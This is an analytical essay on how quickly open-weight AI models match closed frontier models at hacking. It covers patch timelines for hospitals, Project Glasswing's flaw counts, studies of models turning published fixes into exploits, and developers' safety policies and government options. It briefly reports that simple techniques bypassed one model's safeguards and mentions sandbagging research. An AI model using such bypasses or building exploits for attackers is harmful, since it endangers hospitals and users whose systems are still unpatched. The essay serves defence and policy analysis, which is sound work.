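Toner argues that because the cost of matching any given level of AI ability keeps falling, it gets harder every year to keep criminals from using AI to hack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She therefore thinks withholding a capability indefinitely would be intrusive and ineffective. She would rather delay its spread a little and use the time to prepare, for example by training the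 operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack.

The buffer can be longer than the lag because it begins when people can foresee a capability, which may be before any closed model has it. Better forecasting and slower open releases both lengthen the buffer. In practice, many defenders start late. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in the first weeks, while an ordinary hospital knew only that the model existed.

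Toner doesn't promise that this will work. A new technique might make already-public models much better at hacking and end the buffer without warning. Several dangers might also arrive at once. OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network less than eight months after the Mythos announcement, when many organisations were probably still dealing with the flaws from spring.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

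To close a security hole, defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, ship it in an update and install the update. AI has changed the first step most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its early-access programme for defenders, states that several partners now find bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

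Models can also write fixes, but a person usually confirms that the flaw is real and that the fix doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7.

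Shipping depends largely on release schedules, which developers can change. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week.

AI helps defenders least with installing fixes. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart, but other systems are much harder to update. The software blogger jyn points out that critical systems often need somebody on site, or a careful rollout in stages to avoid downtime, and that hospitals and local governments are unlikely to fund this work themselves. Attackers can act before the fixes are installed. In September they began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

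### A hospital with six months

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability and an open-weight model matches it six months (182 days) later, within the four to seven months that AISI measured. Defenders with early access start searching for flaws on the first day. The table shows what happens with one of the flaws they find, in a hospital system and in a browser on a home computer.

| Stage after finding the flaw | Hospital system (days) | Home browser (days) |
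|---|---|---|
| Confirm and report it | 30 | 30 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 14 |
| Ship the fix | 19 | 19 |
| Install the update | 90 | 1 |
| Total | 153 | 64 |

The 14-day figure is Anthropic's average, and the 19-day figure is the median for a group of recent Firefox fixes. The other figures are assumptions. The hospital gets 90 days because a supplier must approve the update and maintenance slots come every few months.

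With a six-month lag, the hospital installs fixes in time only for flaws that defenders find in the first 29 days. For the home browser, defenders have 118 days. If the lag is four months, the hospital installs every fix too late, even for a flaw found on the first day. If it is seven months, defenders have 60 days to find flaws that the hospital can fix in time.

The hospital would gain more time by installing fixes faster than by having AI speed up the earlier steps. If models cut confirmation to five days and writing the fix to three, the hospital would gain 36 days. Halving its installation time would gain 45 days, and would keep helping after the open-weight model arrives. From then on, any attacker can work out the flaw from a published fix. If developers publish the code as soon as they finish the fix, as Mozilla does, the hospital remains open to attack for another 109 days.

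A hospital that can't install updates faster can still limit the damage. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login factor and detailed logs, because these work even if a patch arrives late.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on, instead of selling it to everyone. By 22 May, the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

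Anthropic also had the model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published figures for each step of that work:

| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Real, and as serious as estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Of the flaws that were checked, 91% were real, so false alarms were not the main obstacle. But Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and maintainers had fixed only 14% of those it had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower figure of 6% (97 fixes for 1,596 reports), which apparently covers flaws of every severity.

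Anthropic offered three explanations. Developers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count of fixes was probably too low. Maintainers also already had more work than they could handle. Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, which widened access to the model but did not directly help the volunteer maintainers.

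The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* because almost none of the flaws had patches, and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000. But the low number of fixes seems less mysterious given how early it was and how long each fix takes, and withholding details of unfixed flaws is normal practice.

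In September Anthropic said defenders' head start was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built 50 exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to the Spanish-language account *GLM-5.3*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in such a warning, but Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 fairly close to Mythos Preview.

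Under the assumptions above, 143 days would have been ten days too few for the hospital. Those 143 days already include Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights. If preparation time instead ended when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, defenders had about seven months, and the hospital could have installed fixes for flaws found in roughly the first two months.

### Fixes that guide attackers

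A published fix shows attackers which part of a program was faulty, and they can then attack anyone who has not yet received the update. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and users receiving it the patch gap. Few people used to have the expertise to turn a fix into an exploit. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the attack used.

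In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of that work Mythos Preview could do. They gave it 18 recent fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the programs in web pages. For each fix, the model had the changed code, a severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access. It built working exploits for 8 of them. They also gave it 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. For 8 of those, it built an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models, tested with their safeguards switched off, built fewer exploits.

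The Firefox half of that study tested only the engine, and a complete browser has further protections. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's harder test from October, which used the whole browser and an open-weight model. Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them, and labels them as ordinary improvements. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Epoch AI gave the model, GLM-5.3, a version of Firefox, simple tools and whatever was public on that version's release day. Epoch AI told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work by itself.

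GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped it, including Z.ai's own.

Epoch AI's six out of six and Anthropic's 8 out of 18 can't be compared directly. Anthropic scored each fix separately, whereas Epoch AI's model, like an attacker, could choose among all the unshipped fixes for a version and needed only one that worked. If five fixes were available and each had an independent 44% chance of yielding an exploit, the rate in Anthropic's test, the chance that at least one would work is 95%.

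The cost of about $1,000 per exploit excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent a total of over $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. It spent about as much on Chrome without success, though it warns that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

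Developers can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and by moving them from test versions to users sooner. If Mozilla shipped a fix seven days after publishing it, an attacker who needed two days would have five days left, compared with 17 at the 19-day median. The Windows result shows that private fixes offer less protection than they used to, although Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on closed-source software.

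These results complicate the case for Glasswing. Each fix its partners release gives attackers a clue to the flaw. People whose software updates automatically benefit almost at once, but a hospital that installs updates every three months may be in more danger for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

### "More or less fine"

In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said capabilities like Mythos Preview's "would be an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" if they spread, and Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

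In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert argued that the alarm was excessive because an attacker needs more than weights. He guessed that running a model the size of Claude Mythos would take about 100 AI chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, and tools that few people had. He welcomed the delay before open models catch up, and asked how much defenders could fix with months of private access.

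The cost argument weakened within months. GLM-5.3 should fit on the same eight-chip server as GLM-5.2, at about $580 a day. According to jyn, the cheaper GLM-5.3-flash runs on hardware that costs $5,000 to $15,000, though jyn had no hacking scores for it. By late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) were already calling for urgent action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such hacking abilities from malicious users.

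On 6 October, more than five weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He said the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally come out as an open-weight model in April. He expected more incidents, but he called this "an acceleration" and not "a step change in risk".

People in the industry gave the name "Black October" to a run of serious disclosures later that month. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. Details leaked before the fixes were ready, and the developers had to schedule emergency updates. GitLab fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 that could let an outsider run code on customers' own servers. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026)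 reported that it affected 12 years of releases.

The GitLab flaw also showed how installing a fix can go wrong. Alpine Linux, which makes a widely used version of the Linux operating system, upgraded GitLab on its server but discovered after an attempted attack that this was not enough, because the faulty code was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project then rebuilt the server. Even people who build an operating system made this mistake, so a hospital's IT staff could easily make it too.

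In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) listed eight such incidents from about a week. In one, somebody posted undisclosed Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

Lambert (2026) partly revised his view on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to change how it works with software, at considerable expense and after a period of turbulence. He still thought critics skipped too many of the steps between a software flaw and harm to a victim. For instance, Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would harm nobody until an attacker put it on a website and got people to visit.

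The October disclosures are weak evidence for either side. Defenders with better models will report more flaws, which is partly what disclosure is meant to achieve, but more reports also give attackers more chances to exploit flaws before users install the fixes.

The absence of known attacks by early October was also weak evidence. Five weeks is a short time for an attacker to plan and carry out an attack and for the victim to notice it, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. The British and American warnings about rising AI-assisted attacks came in November and December, after both of Lambert's posts.

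Those warnings described attackers using old weaknesses faster, so Lambert's "acceleration" has so far fitted events better than "disaster". But Lambert's claim was about an open-weight Mythos in April, which nobody has observed. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been fixing flaws for almost five months. The harm since August has been modest, perhaps because the danger was never as great as Wiblin thought, or perhaps because the head start helped. It's hard to tell which without knowing which of the fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

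### Open models in defenders' hands

Lambert also argues that open models help defenders. The usual example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse July's break-in after closed models had refused. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in its newsletter, The Batch, that the incident showed why open models make cyber defence easier. CEPA, a European policy think tank, concluded that AI defence can match AI attack as long as guardrails don't restrict it. Fasano and colleagues, who are much more worried about GLM-5.3, agree that defenders can benefit from it.

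Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further, arguing that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Such a group could change tactics a dozen times in the 90 days that the hospital in the example takes to install one update.

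Papadatos has the stronger argument, at least for organisations without a large technical staff. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face only after the intruder had broken in. A hospital can download the same weights as a ransomware group, but each hospital has to keep its own systems up to date, and the group needs only one that has fallen behind on updates.

The incident is a good argument against closed models that refuse to help defenders in an emergency. Defenders can use open-weight models instead, or developers of closed models can vet defenders in advance. Anthropic does this in its Cyber Verification Program, which switches off some safeguards for approved security professionals. An organisation that has not registered before an attack would still get refusals during it, so keeping an open-weight model ready seems a sensible backup.

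### The next deadline

Martin reports that AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of when anyone will be able to use a frontier capability. The NCSC forecasts that open-weight models will match the closed frontier of December 2026 in 2027, which gives defenders a planning date, though an imprecise one.

If open-weight models reach Astra's level four to seven months after 1 December, when AISI published the Astra results, they will do so between April and July. In the hospital example, the fix for a flaw found on 1 December would arrive on 3 May, a month after the start of that range. Open-weight models could catch up earlier, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October, or later, if their developers find this jump harder to copy. In September jyn guessed that Z.ai would have a model at Astra's level within a year. A hospital that planned around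 that guess could easily be several months late.

A hospital that can't install fixes by spring would gain little from finding more flaws this winter. It would probably gain more from approving fixes faster, separating old equipment from the rest of its network and practising how to work without computers.

### Persuasion and fraud

Defenders cannot make people harder to fool by sending out an update. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general approach to preparation. This approach uses measures that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage.

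Phone companies and platforms could counter fraud by making it harder to open accounts in bulk, banks could delay unusual payments, and victims could get their money back more easily. None of these measures requires people to recognise AI-written messages. In one case, a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls, but the bank, a Glasswing partner, used Mythos Preview to help stop the resulting fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

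Defenders have probably run out of time to prepare for phishing, because small models running on a university's own computers were good enough for the German trial. Stronger models may still make long scams cheaper, so banks have reason to hurry, but they have no clear date to plan for.

An audience is harder to get than a model, so limiting automated accounts may do more to counter AI political persuasion than trying to detect AI text. The effects of persuasion mostly fade, so election officials and platforms should probably concentrate their effort on the last few weeks before a vote.

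## How a short lag changes the choices of developers and governments

When a closed model is unusually good at hacking, its developer can sell it to everyone, offer it only to selected defenders or keep it to itself. Holding it back looks less worthwhile if an open-weight model will give attackers the same ability in a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic have written versions of this argument into their safety policies, and governments have to weigh it when they decide whether to restrict a model. The argument is partly right, but its strength depends on how defenders use those months and how other developers respond.

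### What holding back achieves

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what would exist without it. Suppose a new closed model would lead to 10 successful attacks a month if anyone could use it without safeguards, and an equally capable open-weight model will arrive in L months. Holding back the closed model prevents 10 × L attacks, because attackers can use the open model once it arrives. That is 120 attacks if the lag is 12 months, but only 40 if it is 4 months.

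A shorter lag also reduces the cost of holding back. If holding back loses the developer $50 million in sales and prevents 10 attacks each month, it costs $600 million over a 12-month lag or $200 million over a four-month lag, which is $5 million per prevented attack in both cases. A shorter lag changes this ratio only if some costs are fixed, such as building filters or losing customers who never return. With $200 million of fixed costs, each prevented attack costs $6.7 million with a 12-month lag and $10 million with a four-month lag.

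So far the example has assumed that the danger stays the same over time. Suppose instead that defenders with access to the model fix enough flaws to halve the rate of successful attacks every six months. If attackers and defenders got the model on the same day, there would be about 87 attacks in all (10 × 6 / ln 2). If defenders get it L months before attackers do, they prevent this share of them:

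share prevented = 1 − 2^(−L/6)

| | L = 12 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented at a constant 10 a month | 120 | 40 |
| Attacks prevented if defenders use the time | 65 | 32 |
| Share of all attacks prevented if defenders use the time | 75% | 37% |

Cutting the lag by two-thirds now loses only half the benefit, because the first months, when defenders have fixed the least, are the most dangerous. But if the developer also withholds the model from defenders, they can't start fixing things until attackers get it too. The delay then only postpones the same 87 attacks by L months.

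Real defenders don't all work at the same speed, and the slowest, like the hospital in the earlier example, would gain almost nothing from a four-month lead. The developer also has to estimate the lag, L, and a developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to estimate low. With a seven-month lag, at the top of AISI's range for hacking, defenders would prevent 55% of the attacks, instead of the 37% they would prevent with four months.

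The argument also assumes that the developer can't influence the lag L. Suppose five companies reach the same ability three months apart, and the last one will publish its weights in month 12. Each of the others thinks holding back is worthwhile only if it delays attackers' access by at least four months. The fourth company gets there in month 9, with only three months left, so it releases its model without restrictions. The third, in month 6, expects this and does the same, and so on back to the first company, which releases its model immediately. Attackers get the ability 12 months earlier, although each company thought it was giving up only three months of protection.

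Real companies can't predict each other this well, and even a poorly protected closed service can ban users. Still, a developer that releases early shortens the lag for everyone else, partly because followers can distil its model.

### Clauses about rivals in safety policies

OpenAI's version applies only after a rival has acted. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can develop exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it sets three further conditions:

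- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition is easy to meet when the rival has published weights, because almost any protection on a closed service is stronger than safeguards that users can remove. The first condition also gets easier to meet as more capable open-weight models become available, because each further release adds less risk.

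OpenAI can take rivals into account without using this clause. When its safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI does not require the three conditions for that step.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. By late 2026 OpenAI could argue that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had triggered it, because the model's Firefox exploits seem to fit the description of "High". But the changes OpenAI has announced were towards more caution. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was adding monitoring, had paused some training and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. In September, its *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds and rated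 Astra as the company's first "Critical" model for hacking.

The clause doesn't apply to persuasion, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI handles separately, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI is still studying sandbagging and undermining safeguards, the framework's closest entries to deception, and has no threshold for either that a rival's model could cross.

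Anthropic went further by changing its policy without waiting for a rival to release anything. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

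In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument also favours what a company with competitors would want to do anyway, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

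Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It drops this commitment if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay if necessary. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

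A short lag weakens the first two commitments. The first lapses if a follower is close behind. A single open-weight developer could cancel the second, because that developer would struggle to show that a model with removable safeguards is safe. "Highly capable" here refers roughly to models that can replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model that is excellent at hacking but can do neither of these things doesn't trigger either commitment.

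None of the four updates between April and July restored the promise to pause. In the April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but this isn't a commitment outsiders can hold it to. Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its written commitments require. Six weeks after dropping the promise, it limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. In the example above, this kind of delay prevents attacks because defenders have the model during it.

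### Why followers publish their weights

A developer several months behind the frontier that keeps its model closed is asking customers to pay for an outdated product. Publishing the weights gives customers other reasons to choose the model, including a lower price and a copy that nobody can withdraw. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance sees lower AI costs as a benefit across industries. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's focus on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

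Wider adoption doesn't automatically make the developer money. Suppose that after a developer publishes a model's weights, it hosts only a third of the model's total use, and competition from other hosts halves its profit on each request. Total use would have to grow sixfold for the developer to earn as much profit as before.

Other benefits may offset what a developer gives up by publishing its model's weights. A successful open model brings publicity and attracts engineers, and outside programmers build tools for it for free. Chinese policy also favours publication, and Xi Jinping has backed open weights. Foreign companies that use Chinese models depend less on American services, which Beijing presumably welcomes.

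Z.ai also presents publishing model weights as a way to help defenders. Axios reports that the company responded to worries about GLM-5.3 by calling for an "open shield" against open attack surfaces. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This work is useful, but it also advertises the model, and Z.ai could have done it without publishing the weights.

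Developers also have reasons not to publish their models. Other companies that host a published model take business from its developer, rivals can distil it more easily than a closed one, and a major attack using it could damage the developer or prompt its government to act. These reasons should become stronger as a follower gets closer to the frontier, because a developer with the world's best model could sell it on quality and would give away much more by publishing it.

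Developers following the frontier showed some caution in 2026 but kept publishing their models' weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Moonshot removed some hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. According to The Next Web, Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. If a Chinese developer overtook the American ones and then kept its best model closed, the lag could grow without any new law. Governments can't count on this, since a slightly weaker competitor would still have strong reasons to publish.

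### Where governments can intervene

An ability usually spreads in four steps. Most American measures affect the first two, in which the ability appears in a closed model and a follower then reproduces it.

| Measure | Step it affects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Use of the closed model | Leaves open-weight models alone |
| White House vetting framework | Release of the closed model | Voluntary, and reportedly exempts open-weight models |
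| Action against distillation | Reproduction | Followers can spread their requests over many accounts |
| Chip controls | Reproduction and large-scale use | Smuggling and rented chips |
| Chinese rules on AI | Publication | Aimed mostly at political content and social stability |
| Rules for hosting companies | Use of the open-weight model | No effect on private copies |

The June order treated the use of a hosted model as an export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use the two models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including defenders.

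Even a permanent ban would have kept Mythos 5's level of ability from foreign attackers for only about five months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. It would have made no difference to attackers who already lacked access to Mythos 5.

The government has since become more involved in choosing who gets new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carries a July CNBC story, based on two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI previously made that choice through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases. That month, the White House also set up a clearinghouse with industry to deal with software flaws. This could help more than the access decisions, because organisations benefit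 from fixes even without access to the model.

According to Martin, Anthropic decided in December to stop all customers from using Claude to break encryption. It did so after news reports of pressure from the National Security Agency on AI companies to limit work of this kind. The block will protect encrypted data only until an open-weight model can break the encryption, so its value depends on how many organisations switch to stronger encryption before then.

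President Trump signed an executive order on the most serious AI risks on 2 June, and officials then drew up a framework for testing advanced models' hacking ability before release. Three people familiar with the policy said that it would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In October the government had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

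The exemption for open-weight models matters less for Chinese developers than for American ones. A voluntary American scheme could not make Z.ai delay a release, and CAISI can test its models as soon as the weights are public. But an American developer that wanted to avoid vetting could publish its model's weights, which would be riskier than keeping them closed if the model is good at hacking.

Action against distillation could slow reproduction by taking away one of the followers' cheaper sources of training data, though they have others. Chip controls affect every follower that depends on imported chips, whatever method it uses. By the earlier estimate, slower growth in Chinese computing power could lengthen a six-month lag to eight months. In the example at the start of this section, that would raise the share of attacks prevented from 50% to 60%. The gain is worth having, but it would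 take about a year to appear, and controls cannot affect weights that are already public.

Beijing has more power than Washington over the publication of model weights, because it can order Chinese companies not to publish. But Webster, cited in The Next Web, observes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. That focus could change if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese companies, which can't download fixes any faster than anyone else.

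Governments can still regulate the companies that host open-weight models after the weights are published. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require these hosts, along with developers and users, to secure the systems they control. A government could go further and require hosts to check customers and look for attacks, though the most determined attackers would move to foreign hosts or their own servers.

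American policy on open weights was still unsettled in early December. In August, Axios wrote that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, which suggests that it took the possibility of restrictions seriously.

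### Restriction, openness and adaptation

The case for restricting open-weight models starts from the fact that published weights can't be withdrawn. If a government waits for proof that a model is dangerous, that proof may be an attack, and restrictions would come too late. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A milder policy would require testing any powerful model before release, whether open or closed. Amodei favours this, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), though he also thinks open models "potentially present a higher risk".

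Restriction works only if it covers nearly every developer capable of building such a model. An American ban would stop companies like Nvidia and Thinking Machines from publishing open-weight models. It would also deprive law-abiding defenders of the strongest ones, which are Chinese, while attackers willing to break the law could still get them. The argument for restriction is much stronger if Washington and Beijing agree on it than if either acts alone. Each would have to believe that the other was complying, although a breach would be easy to see because published weights are public. Even then, restricting open weights would do nothing about attackers who use closed models. Semafor mentions reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, plans attacks mostly with closed models.

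Supporters of openness can point to existing benefits, such as lower prices, independent research and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. They can also point out that a restriction is certain to do some harm now, while its later benefits are uncertain, especially if a foreign developer publishes a similar model within months.

But few of these benefits depend on publishing a dangerous ability immediately. A company that wants a cheap model to summarise documents loses little if the newest one arrives six months later, because it can use the previous one. Defenders who need the newest hacking ability can get it through vetted access, as Z.ai's security partners did. The case for openness is therefore a much stronger argument for open-weight models in general than for releasing a particular model as soon as it is ready. A follower could lose customers by waiting six months. That is a serious commercial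 problem, but a rule that applied to all its competitors would reduce it.

Adaptation, which Toner favours, starts from the assumption that the ability will spread. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a period when defenders have an advantage that may not last. It wants governments to invest in security before offensive abilities become widely available. Adaptation needs no agreement with Beijing and would help even if forecasts of the lag were wrong. It also works against attackers who use closed models or old tools.

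The organisations with the most to do, such as hospitals, are often the least able to do it within four to seven months. OpenAI's proposal mentions underfunded maintenance and recovery, which governments could pay for. Without that money, adaptation lets AI developers move quickly while hospitals and local governments bear much of the cost. OpenAI also has an interest in this approach, since its own models are among those defenders have to prepare for.

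Adaptation and delay work better together, because delay prevents attacks only if defenders use the time, and they can do more with a longer delay. This favours giving vetted defenders early access and paying to install fixes as well as to find flaws, whatever governments decide about open weights. It also gives some support to OpenAI's idea of "pacing the frontier", in which leading developers and governments would coordinate so that safety keeps up with new abilities. A slower frontier would postpone the next jump in abilities, so a hospital could finish installing one round of fixes before the next began, but it would not lengthen the lag for an ability that closed models already have.
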